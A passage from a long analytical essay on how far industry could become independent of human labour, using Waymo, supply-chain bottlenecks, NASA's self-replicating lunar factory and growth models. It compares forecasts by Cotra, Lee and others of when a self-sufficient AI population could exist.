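| Design, installation and repair | Engineers and technicians at Fanuc, its dealers and its customers |

Robot joints need gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement with almost no play. Nabtesco supplies more than half of the gears used worldwide in the joints of medium and large robots, so even a plant that assembled robots without people would stop soon after Nabtesco stopped making them.

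A company skilled at assembling robots can still have trouble getting magnets for them, as Tesla has. China makes around nine tenths of the world's strongest permanent magnets, which robots need for small, powerful motors. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for some of them, and Musk said this had affected work on Tesla's Optimus robot.

Humanoid robots are less mature products than industrial arms, and their makers rely more on people to assemble them. Designs change often, so an automated line for one model may not be worth building. Automating assembly should become easier as sales grow, but a humanoid will require more parts from outside suppliers than an arm does, because it has more joints and needs batteries, hands and many more sensors.

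### Waymo's cars and the people behind them

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a Google project in 2009, is a better test of what happens as a robot matures than humanoids, which are still so new. Its cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026).

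The same article reports that on November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused its driverless freeway rides across the United States for the second time that year but continued its city rides.

Freeways are in some ways simpler than streets, with no pedestrians and everyone going the same way. The trouble came from an unusual situation that most human drivers would have understood at once. Self-driving cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still do badly in rare cases like this, and repair work in a mine or a power grid consists largely of rare cases.

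Both sides of the dispute over control can cite Waymo as evidence. Cotra thinks that inadequate software held back self-driving cars, which seems right because people had been driving cars for more than a century. Lee recalls that Waymo's software could handle 99 percent of situations about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. Even after the technology worked, the company needed years to build cars and get permission to use them.

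Waymo's driverless cars still get human help while driving. Waymo told the US Senate in early 2026 that about 70 remote assistants, roughly half of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. The assistants answer questions that the cars send in unclear situations, such as whether a lane is closed, but they don't steer.

That is one assistant for every 43 cars. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about four people per post, so Waymo would need around 300 assistants, or one for every ten cars. An ordinary taxi running day and night would need about four drivers, so by this measure Waymo has eliminated nearly 98 percent of the driving labor.

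The measure leaves out everyone else. Workers at Waymo's depots clean the cars, plug in the chargers and replace tires. Others collect broken-down cars, and a factory in Arizona installs the sensors on vehicles that carmakers have built elsewhere. A Waymo car also can't leave if a passenger leaves a door open, and in Atlanta the company has paid delivery drivers about $11 to close it.

A forgotten door is a small problem because someone is nearly always nearby. The system works less well when many cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars also sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived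 together that the assistants fell behind, and cars waited in the intersections until Waymo suspended the service.

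## Why mostly automated is not the same as independent

Waymo has eliminated nearly 98 percent of the labor of driving a taxi, but its cars still sat in intersections when the remote assistants fell behind. Needing people for the remaining 2 percent hardly affects how large a taxi company can grow, but it matters a great deal to whether the taxis would keep running without them. The same is true of industry as a whole, so forecasts of rapid growth can be mistaken for forecasts of independence.

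### One task in twenty

Binder argues that growth would not slow much if a few jobs still needed people. If machines take over 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers who did those 19 can move to the remaining one, so production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. Binder expects that by then someone will probably have worked out how to automate the last task too.

The figure of 20 is based on the assumptions that every task takes the same amount of labor and that any worker can learn the remaining task. If that task took a tenth of all working hours, the limit would be 10 instead of 20. If it were finding faults in chip factories, most former truck drivers would need years of training before they could do it.

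A simple formula separates growth from survival:

Y = min(K, L / h)

- Y is output.
- K is the most that the machines could produce if they had all the human help they needed.
- L is the number of workers available.
- h is the number of workers needed for each unit of output.

Suppose a company's 1,000 workers make 1,000 tractors a year, so h is 1. If machines take over 19 tasks in 20, h falls to 0.05, and the same workers can support an output of 20,000 tractors once the company has enough machines. But if the workers disappear, L falls to zero and output stops for any h above zero, even one in a million.

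The company that grows 20-fold still has 1,000 employees, who eat as much as before, so its indirect dependence on the biosphere has fallen per tractor but not in total.

Stocks delay the halt in production when people stop working. If the only task people still do is making a chemical, and the warehouse holds 300 days' supply, production can continue for 300 days after they stop. Growth shortens this time unless the stocks grow too. An economy 20 times as large would empty the same warehouse in 15 days.

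### A hundred processes for a year

Automating every task would not be enough if the machines then broke down. Suppose an industry without people depends on 100 essential processes, such as making photoresist or pumping water out of a mine, and each has a 99 percent chance of running unattended for a year. The chance that all of them keep running is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. On average, 99 of the 100 would still be running at the end of the year, but at least one would probably have stopped, and the others would stop as they ran out of what it supplied.

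The 99 percent figure is generous by present standards. SDStaff Una, the power engineer, expected nearly the whole North American grid to fail within a day.

Multiplying the chances together assumes that failures are independent, meaning that a stoppage in one process doesn't make a stoppage in another more or less likely. But real failures often share a cause. In the extreme case where a single cause, such as a grid collapse, accounted for every failure, all 100 processes would stop together, and the chance of a year without a stoppage would be 99 percent.

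Spare capacity changes the result much more. The table below compares one production line per process with two, when either line can meet the whole demand:

| Arrangement | All 100 processes running after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One line each, no repairs | 37% | 0.004% |
| Two independent lines each, no repairs | 99% | 40% |
| Two independent lines each, with failed lines replaced every year | 99% | 90% |
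| The same, but a tenth of each line's risk comes from causes that stop both | 90% | 34% |

A second line makes failure unlikely in the first year, but without repairs, failure within a decade is more likely than not. Lasting longer requires machines that can repair one another and replace one another, abilities that correspond to the middle two of the four levels of independence.

Backups that share a weakness help much less, as the last row shows. For example, as Hurricane Helene approached, Spruce Pine's two quartz companies stopped work on the same day.

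### The last one percent of a job

The economist Michael Kremer used similar multiplication in his O-ring theory of 1993, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, making a product takes several tasks, each with a quality q between 0 and 1. The quality is roughly the share of the product's value that survives the task. Output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together:

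q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

One badly done task can ruin everyone else's work, and a company can't fix this by hiring two careless workers in place of one careful one.

The theory also helps explain why people might keep a small part of a job for a long time. If workers do nine of a product's ten tasks at a quality of 0.90, raising the tenth from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 3.5 percent of the product's full value. If machines do the nine at 0.99, the same improvement adds about 8.2 percent. Automating most of the work makes it more important to do the rest well, so a company has good reason to keep a person on the last task as long as that person does it better than a machine.

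In his conversation with Cotra, Lee expects companies to follow roughly this path, automating 95 to 99 percent of a job, hiring someone for the rest, and then expanding the whole system (Cotra and Lee). He would change his mind if manufacturers sold growing numbers of humanoid robots that could step into ordinary jobs. In that case, he thinks the automated share might reach 100 percent after a decade or so.

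Planners have aimed for this kind of near-automation before. In the mid-1970s, a Japanese government project called "Methodology for Unmanned Manufacturing" designed a factory in which ten people would do the work of about 750, according to Freitas and Zachary (1981). Despite the project's name, the factory would still have needed human workers, though almost 99 percent fewer.

The last few percent of the work can also require far more than a few percent of the workers, because it is spread over many sites. Suppose that 10,000 mines, substations and pumping stations employ ten people each, or 100,000 in total. If machines take over 99 percent of the work, the rest is only enough to occupy 1,000 people. But if each site needs one person within reach at all hours, and covering a full week takes four people, the sites need 40,000 people, and the workforce falls by only 60 percent.

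The total depends on how long the remaining work can wait. If a fault can go unrepaired for a week, one traveling crew can look after many sites, and the total could fall much closer to 1,000, but a flooding mine or a jammed smelter can't wait that long.

### Closure and the lunar factory

NASA's proposal for a lunar factory came from a ten-week summer study in 1980. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the study's leaders at first avoided the controversial idea of machines that copy themselves. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, then insisted that the study address it, and four participants formed their own team to do so.

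The attraction of self-copying machinery was speed. An earlier NASA working group had calculated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while machinery that could copy itself would take less than 20.

The factory would need complete closure to copy itself without help. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system makes for itself. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the study's chapter on the design, also counts control of the whole process as part of closure and calls this information closure. Cotra's imagined AI population, which directs a thousand untrained people through earpieces, would have information closure but would still need people to do the physical work.

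Earlier studies of space factories that couldn't copy themselves found that 90 to 96 percent closure was possible. The other 4 to 10 percent, which engineers called "vitamin parts", would have to come from Earth. These were parts that were light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

A design published by the National Space Society shows how little the percentage reveals. The factory, in space, would use about 143,000 tons of material from the Moon and 4,900 tons from Earth, so imports make up only about 3 percent of the weight:

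| Import from Earth | Tons |
|---|---|
| Parts for klystrons (tubes that generate microwaves) | 3,500 |
| Parts for power converters | 700 |
| Kapton tape, a heat-resistant plastic | 420 |
| Foaming agents | 240 |
| Dopants | 21 |

Dopants are the trace elements that give silicon the electrical properties a solar cell needs. They account for about 0.014 percent of the factory's materials, but without them its solar cells would produce no useful power. Measuring closure by weight made sense for NASA because heavier cargo costs more to launch, but it is almost no help in predicting how long a factory would last if deliveries stopped.

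The lunar factory was to start as a 100-ton "seed" that could make another 100 tons of its own components each year. Freitas and Zachary estimated how much lunar soil it would have to process to obtain every element it needed:

| List of materials | Elements | Soil per kilogram of product |
|---|---|---|
| Based on American industry in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Based on a simpler list of what Americans consume | 28 | 1,631 kg |
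| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

With each of the three lists, the factory could get more than 90 percent of its material by weight from only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The last few percent accounted for most of the digging, because some elements are very rare in lunar soil. Freitas and Zachary therefore suggested that importing the last 5 to 10 percent might be cheaper. They also showed that designing machines to use fewer and more common elements would make full closure easier.

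These figures concern chemical elements, and having the right elements is much easier than making the right parts. For example, the seed was supposed to make its own electronics. A single modern EUV lithography machine weighs more than the entire seed, although the lunar factory would have needed only the much simpler chips of its time.

The same chapter considers whether the list of necessary parts ever comes to an end. Making a part takes machines, which contain other parts, which take other machines. Let r be the average number of new kinds of part that each part adds to the list. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. If r stays below 1, a list that starts with N kinds of part grows to:

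N / (1 − r)

A list of 10,000 parts would grow to 20,000 if r were 0.5, to 100,000 if it were 0.9, and to a million if it were 0.99. The list for the world economy must be finite, since people already make all their machines with other machines. But the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" could be the size of a town or a continent, and the NASA team concluded that its size was unknown.

Later designs were meant to reach closure in stages. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) estimates how much equipment and time a lunar industry would need before it could sustain itself and expand. The first machines would make only some of their own parts, and Earth would supply the rest until later generations of machines could make them. The plan relies on progress in robotics and 3D printing, and on a functioning industry on Earth throughout the early stages. Automated industry on Earth would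 likewise rely on human suppliers until it could meet all its own needs.

### Could an industrial core break away?

In January 2026, users of the online forum LessWrong debated how large a self-contained machine economy on Earth would have to be. One participant, a manufacturing engineer, was responding to the claim that automating a share X of the economy can multiply output by at most 1 / (1 − X). When X is 95 percent, the limit is 20, which is Binder's figure.

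The engineer thought even this limit was too low, because it assumes that every part of the economy has to grow together. During the Industrial Revolution, factories multiplied without a matching increase in lawsuits or medical care. A core of automated mines, smelters and machine shops could likewise grow mainly by supplying itself, since its robots wouldn't need schools, doctors or vacations.

A critic answered that nearly every industry needs the same staples, such as steel, concrete and copper wire. A factory that doesn't use them directly depends on one that does, usually within about three steps up its supply chain. To separate from the rest of the economy, a core in the Australian outback would have to make almost all of these staples at competitive prices. By then it would be at least as large as a big country's economy.

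The engineer accepted that the core would be very large but argued that it would be far smaller than today's manufacturing, most of which serves consumers. The critic agreed that it would be a boring country, with no fine cheese, wine or art. By the end, they disagreed more about how small each industry in the core could be than about which industries it would contain.

Simplifying products and the way they are made could eliminate some human tasks without better robots. For example, people usually install bundles of flexible wiring because robots have trouble handling them. Some electric car parts use stiff metal conductors instead, which a machine can bolt into place. Similarly, refrigerator makers produce insulating foam inside the walls rather than cutting and fitting soft sheets.

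The engineer makes a stronger case for growth than for independence, because the core would buy whatever it can't make, including semiconductors and rare earths, from the outside economy. It could grow very fast this way, but it would still need people to sell it chips. The engineer suggested that making chips could wait. It could for a while, since at Meta's failure rates half of a stock of GPUs would still work after 7 to 21 years. But if the core couldn't make new ones, its AI population would shrink.

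The critic's condition about prices matters less for survival. A core that sells to human customers has to compete with ordinary steelmakers, but if everyone else were gone, it could use steel that took ten times as much effort to make, as long as it had enough energy and machines left for everything else.

Binder's technical analysis gives some idea of what the core would contain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data for 398 industries to find the mix that would let a fully automated economy grow fastest. Six existing sectors would make up most of its output:

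| Sector | Share of US output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Together they make up about 62 percent of the imagined economy but only about 10 percent of today's, which supports the engineer's point that much of the present economy is unnecessary. But the core would still include most kinds of heavy industry, as the critic said.

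Neither column shows how small the core could be, because input–output tables are based on the assumption that a factory's inputs shrink in proportion to its output, so half an economy needs half as much of everything. Real factories have minimum sizes. Nobody can build a thousandth of a lithography machine, and a plant designed to supply the whole world with a rare chemical may not work if it is scaled down to supply one town.

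Another part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how an automated sector might get started. In the model, investors supply the sector with outside goods, and it reinvests everything it makes. The sector's long-run growth rate doesn't depend on how much investors put in. But the model assumes that robots can do all the work, so it can't show whether a real sector could manage without outside suppliers.

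In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, Collier doubted that anyone could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Collier said companies have strong reasons to automate chipmaking, but perhaps much weaker ones to automate production of the thousands of minor products it depends on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to make those products, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. That would solve the incentive problem, because nobody would need a special machine for each product, but a separate AI economy would still have to make just as many products.

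### What would settle the dispute

A complete parts list would be the most direct evidence. Engineers could start with a few essential machines, such as a robot, a transformer and an etching tool, and trace every part back to the machines and materials needed to make it. If most of the parts they found after the first few rounds were already on the list, r would be well below 1 and the core could be fairly compact. If they kept finding more specialized chemicals and instruments in each round, the critic would be right. The engineers would also need to find the smallest workable plant for each item.

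The experience of large countries supports the critic so far, at least for modern technology. No country makes advanced chips using only its own machines and materials. China, which has the world's largest manufacturing sector, was still trying to build a working EUV machine in late 2025. This doesn't show that the task requires a larger economy than China's, since buying abroad was cheaper for decades and nobody had a strong reason to make everything at home. Older chips would also need a much smaller supply chain, though AI systems might run too slowly on them to manage the core.

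The NASA team proposed working toward closure through a series of experiments. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from ready-made sections, and the copy would have to make another copy to prove that it had inherited the ability. Later robots would work from smaller components, then from metal bars and sheets, and finally from raw minerals. Freitas and Merkle report that NASA's incoming leadership chose not to fund the plan.

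A modern version could test existing industry. Several companies could close off a mine, a smelter and a machine factory for a year and record every delivery, repair visit and call for advice, listing each item separately with how long the sites could have gone without it. If the list grew shorter every year, and machines inside the boundary started making the things on it, the core would be moving toward independence. If output rose while the list stayed the same, the core would be growing without becoming more independent.

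## How soon the threshold could be crossed

Any date for the threshold is a judgment, because nobody has closed off a mine and a machine factory for a year to see what they still need from people. The two most explicit judgments differ by about forty years.

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Cotra thought that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, the AI systems could probably keep running and growing for centuries. When Cotra and Lee debated later that year, Lee put the chance of a self-sufficient AI population within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

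They disagree much less about how soon AI could have the necessary mental abilities than about how soon there could be enough robots for it to operate. Lee had already said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had those abilities within ten years, but he doubted there would be enough robots.

Part of this disagreement is about whether today's robots have good enough hands and last long enough. Lee also expects that once somebody has a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired copies. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate from a clear trend, such as production of good robot bodies doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production is under way, but said nobody can predict when robots will become durable enough for it to begin. Cotra thought they disagreed about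 whether a trend had started because they disagreed about whether existing humanoids count toward it.

The starting date matters a lot. If shipments doubled every year from the 90,000 humanoids that Bank of America expects in 2026, and no robot wore out, the total would pass 100 million around 2035 and a billion about three years later. That is at the fast end of Lee's range, and it fits Cotra's forecast if the doubling has already begun. The same growth fits Lee's forecast if a good enough prototype doesn't appear until about 2060.

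They also differ on how quickly industry would adopt robots that worked. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies are already automating their own research, and they could buy or replace suppliers that moved too slowly. This argument is more convincing for chip designers than for mines and power grids. Driverless mining trucks have existed for almost two decades, but most mining equipment still has a human operator. China's driverless fleet, however, has grown very quickly since 2024.

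Lee assigns a small chance to "never" based on a comparison with birds. Airplanes outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. Human hands may likewise have advantages that steel and plastic can't match. Lee thinks sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way around this, though it might take a different kind of technology and decades of work.

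Cotra thinks a different kind of technology could also be a shortcut. Very intelligent AI systems might direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves, and an AI population could then become self-sufficient without millions of humanoids. Cotra finds it hard to call this very unlikely. Lee expects such discoveries to take much longer, and sales of humanoids provide no evidence about which of them is right.

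### What would change their minds

Both named the progress of humanoid robots when asked what to look for over the next two or three years. Cotra wants graphs of how fast robotic hands are improving and how fast companies are making humanoids. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which mass production tends to reduce. If not, engineers still have something to discover. She would move her forecast later if robots stopped getting better at coping with small changes in their surroundings.

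Lee would watch the number of humanoids and their abilities, but especially their cost and how easily they can be repaired. Cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with clumsy hands if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs, so a rapid rise in the number of mediocre robots would be a sign that he was wrong.

Cotra and Lee would interpret progress in specialized machines differently. Suppose that by 2029 chip factories and power stations have automated many more tasks with fixed arms and purpose-built vehicles, but companies have made few humanoids. Cotra would count this as the automation she expects, while Lee would take it as a sign that people were keeping an essential role beside the specialized machines.

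### People directed by AI, then robots, then tiny machines

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a path to full automation in three stages. In the first, AI does the planning and provides the expertise, while people do the physical work. They wear cameras and microphones so that the AI can advise them. In the second, robots replace those workers, and factories full of robots make more robots. In the third, very small machines build things much faster than ordinary factories.

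Forethought estimates that AI direction alone could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase |
|---|---|
| Average workers approach the best workers | About 2 times |
| Average companies approach the best companies | About 3 times |
| Office workers move into manual jobs | About 2 times |

Multiplying the three gains gives 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. Even 10 is probably too high. Good companies are productive partly because they hire good workers, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Doubling the number of workers in a factory without adding machines also less than doubles its output.

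This stage doesn't reduce dependence on the biosphere, because it needs more manual workers than today's economy does.

The important number for robots is their population's doubling time. According to Forethought, the world's robot population most recently doubled in six years. To estimate how fast robots could multiply if they did all the work themselves, Forethought first compares the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would take about two years to add as much value as those assets are worth. (Forethought prints both figures as billions instead of trillions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) Running factories day and night under better management could cut this to a year or less.

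The other estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It pays for itself in five months, but a robot population could not double that fast, because it would also need new factories. Suppose a factory normally spreads its construction cost over ten years of production. For the robot population to double in one year, the new factory has to earn back that cost in one year, so each robot carries ten times as much of it. Forethought again estimates a doubling time of about a year, though with less confidence.

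Growth would then speed up as companies learned to make robots more cheaply. Forethought expects, based on other industries, that the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

The third stage could be faster still, because small things generally take less time to build. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and Forethought uses these as rough limits for machines that copy themselves. But flies and rats multiply this quickly only when plants or other animals have already made their food. Their doubling times show how fast a small, complex body can grow from rich ingredients, which is easier than making one from rock and sunlight.

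### The fastest possible growth

Binder reaches a similar doubling time with a more detailed method. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could expand if it put everything it made back into production. In a simple form, the calculation looks for the growth rate g that balances this equation:

x = Ax + gKx

- x is the list of what each industry produces in a year.
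- A is the table of recipes, including replacements for worn-out equipment.
- K lists the buildings and machines that each industry must have in place for every dollar of yearly output.

The left side is everything the economy makes. The right side divides it into the part that goes into current production and the part that expands the stock of equipment.

The two-industry economy used earlier for counting workers can be solved by hand. Suppose power stations need $3 of installed machines for each dollar of electricity they produce a year, and machine factories need $1 for each dollar of machines they produce a year. Out of every $1 million of machines produced, the machine factories use $200,000. They also buy $100,000 of electricity, and power stations use up $20,000 of machines to make it. That leaves $780,000 of machines for expansion.

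To make another $1 million of machines a year, the economy has to put $1 million of machines into new factories and $300,000 into the power stations that supply them. The growth rate is therefore 780,000 divided by 1,300,000, or 0.6 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.6 years, or about 14 months.

Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year comes from the same calculation for 402 American industries. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also be pointless without workers to staff them.

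The tables have a decent record of predicting physical needs. In 1945, Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method, used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. But that economy was full of people and growing at an ordinary pace.

Binder also tested several complications:

| Change to the calculation | Doubling time |
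|---|---|
| None | About 1 year |
| Factories take time to build | Well under 2 years |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| People consume half of output | 20 months |

Robots make surprisingly little difference. In the two-industry example, machine factories employ 3 people per $1 million of output and power stations employ 1. If a $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces four people, the robots add only about $23,000 to the $1.3 million cost of expansion. If each robot cost $300,000 instead, doubling would take about 16 months rather than 14. (This ignores the robots' own wear and the computers that control them.)

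In the technical analysis behind Binder's article, making robots and chips ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years if factories keep today's operating hours. Binder's claim that this would not significantly slow growth is therefore a little too strong, although growth would still be far faster than any large economy has ever achieved.

Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so depleted mines could make it much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy very much. Oil is the exception, and Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them at that scale would heat the planet, which would seriously harm an industry that still depended on farmers.

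### Getting there from today's economy

The yearly doubling applies to an economy already organized for growth, with far more machinery and metal production than any country has now. Binder modeled the transition to such an economy separately, using a simplified table of 71 industries and assuming that AI able to do all the work arrived at once. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Growth would be slow at first because power stations need a lot of equipment and are already a large part of the economy. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

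That is about the number needed to replace the 46 million people counted earlier in mining, chips and electricity. A robot that never stopped would work as many hours as about four full-time workers, so replacing all 46 million would take roughly 10 million robots at human speed, or 26 million at 40 percent of it. Suppliers and remote sites would add to both figures. In an economy like Binder's, the need for this many robots would therefore probably delay the threshold by years rather than decades.

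During those years, industry might need more people than before. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers at the start of the boom, and thinks it plausible that more people would take factory jobs during it. Like Forethought's first stage, this would make industry most dependent on manual workers shortly before it stopped needing them. Serious damage to farmland or the climate in that period could stop the transition.

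None of these calculations predicts when full automation will arrive. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AI able to do all human mental work will come in 2030 or 2050. But he argues that the automation of physical work would follow quickly, because operating a robot from a distance is a remote job. An AI that could do every remote job could therefore run any machine that a skilled person can run through a screen.

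The logic is sound, but it applies only to an AI that can do every remote job, which is a very high standard. A system could write excellent software and prove theorems but still be too poor at guiding a gripper to meet it. The argument shows that an AI meeting this standard could work through robots, but not that one will arrive soon.

### If physical work takes decades longer

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, can be much harder for computers than chess or algebra. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this observation to a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI eventually takes over every essential task as computing power grows. Bara's version assumes that physical tasks take much more computing power than mental ones.

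In Bara's numerical example, AI can take over a type of work once the world has enough computing power to do all of it:

t = ln(αL / Q₀) / g

- t is the number of years until that happens.
- α is the computing needed to replace one hour of human work. It is 10¹⁴ operations for mental work and 10²¹ for physical work, ten million times as many.
- L is the amount of work to replace, one billion hours a year.
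- Q₀ is the computing available at the start, 10²² operations a year.
- g is its growth rate, 0.2, or about 22 percent a year.

Mental work needs ten times the initial supply of computing, which takes 11.5 years to reach. Physical work needs a hundred million times that initial supply, which takes 92 years.

Small changes to the inputs shift these dates a lot. Bara holds the computing cost of each task constant, but Forethought reports that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that AI programs double in efficiency every year or less. Together, those trends would double the useful supply of computing about every eight months with no increase in spending.

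The starting figure also looks wrong. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second, but the example uses 10²² per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the example seems to start with far too little computing. Pushing the other way, a billion hours is the work of only half a million full-time employees. The table shows how these changes affect the result:

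| Assumptions | Mental work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Bara's example | 11.5 years | 92 years |
| Useful computing doubles every 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| Starting capacity of 10²² operations per second | Already possible | 6 years |
| The same, with 100 times as much work to replace | Already possible | 29 years |

The last two rows keep Bara's growth rate of 22 percent. The estimates for physical work range from 6 to 92 years, so the example is better as an illustration of how a long gap could arise than as a forecast. The model also does not include robots, so it estimates when computers could control the work, whether or not anyone had built the machines to do it.

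Bara also considers a world in which some essential physical task is infinitely expensive to automate. People would then keep that job forever, and industry would never cross the threshold, which Lee thinks is possible. But the task is an assumption of the model, and Bara doesn't identify a real one. Human bodies do all of these jobs on a modest supply of food, so it would be strange if automating one were literally infinitely expensive, though it is easier to believe that the cost could be too high for the next fifty years.

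### What other forecasts measure

Most well-known AI forecasts concern mental work, so they don't directly predict when the threshold will be crossed. A recent example comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

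Their main evidence is an assessment by METR, which found that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI was probably responsible for most of the continuing speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working to produce this speedup. Progress comes from both larger computers and better methods, so doubling the pace through methods alone requires improving them perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If better methods depend equally on researchers' work and on computing for experiments, the researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

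This is strong evidence about mental work, where Cotra and Lee disagreed least. It applies to robots only to the extent that faster thinking can speed up hardware development. If the same assumption held for robot engineering, with engineers' work and physical experiments equally important, making the engineers ten times as fast would speed up progress only about threefold, roughly the square root of ten. The fifty years of progress Lee expects would then take about sixteen years. This estimate is crude, since building factories and testing parts for wear may not speed up at all, but it suggests that Lee's median should move earlier if the speedup at Anthropic spreads to robotics.

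*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) divides automation into stages according to how output would change if people disappeared. At the first stage, "adequacy", machines can produce at least something by themselves. At "parity", losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, because working with them would no longer be worth the trouble.

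In Cotra's account in Planned Obsolescence, AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years of April 2026, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need. Automating AI production, including the mines and power stations, would then mainly require making and deploying enough robots. On this timeline, about five years would remain for the physical work before early 2036. Binder's model of the transition suggests that five years could be enough, but only if the robots can already do every necessary job at the start.

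Other experts expect even mental automation to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked about AI that could do at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the institute's panel would agree that such AI existed. Assuming this happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The median date for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, was 2047.

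Those dates assume the milestone arrives this century, so the overall chances are lower. Combining the experts' median answers gives about 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Someone who held those views and thought robots would come even later would be closer to Lee than to Cotra. But the milestone also includes work that machines could survive without, such as law and advertising, and an AI population with no human competitors wouldn't have to meet its cost limit.

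The forecasts measure different things:

| Forecast | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Full self-sufficiency | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| Lee | Full self-sufficiency | Median of about 2076 |
| Lifland and colleagues | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most tasks in mainly non-physical jobs | Expert median of 2050, if before 2100 |
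| Binder | Growth after full automation | None |

Forecasts of mental work can also shift by years within months. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, but by November 2026 the group expected automated researchers the following year. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, one model had reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative. These errors are a reason to take early dates seriously, but they came from software, where a new model can be used everywhere on the day it is released.

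### What to measure

Progress toward the threshold would show up in workplaces before anyone could prove that industry had crossed it. Six measurements would be especially useful:

| Indicator | Recent evidence | Sign that the threshold is near |
|---|---|---|
| Output after a month with nobody on site or on call | No known trial at an advanced chip factory | Most output continues at every kind of site |
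| People each site must have within reach | Nearly 200 underground per shift at one of China's most automated coal mines | None |
| Repairs that machines complete without a remote operator | A person controls Lam Research's robot for cleaning etching chambers | Nearly all, including unfamiliar faults |
| Working life of robot hands | About a month driving screws at XPeng | Robots can replace hands faster than they wear out |
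| General-purpose robots in regular production jobs | At most tens per car plant in trials | Tens of millions, across many industries |
| Essential supplies from plants that need people | Photoresist, precision gears and many others | None |

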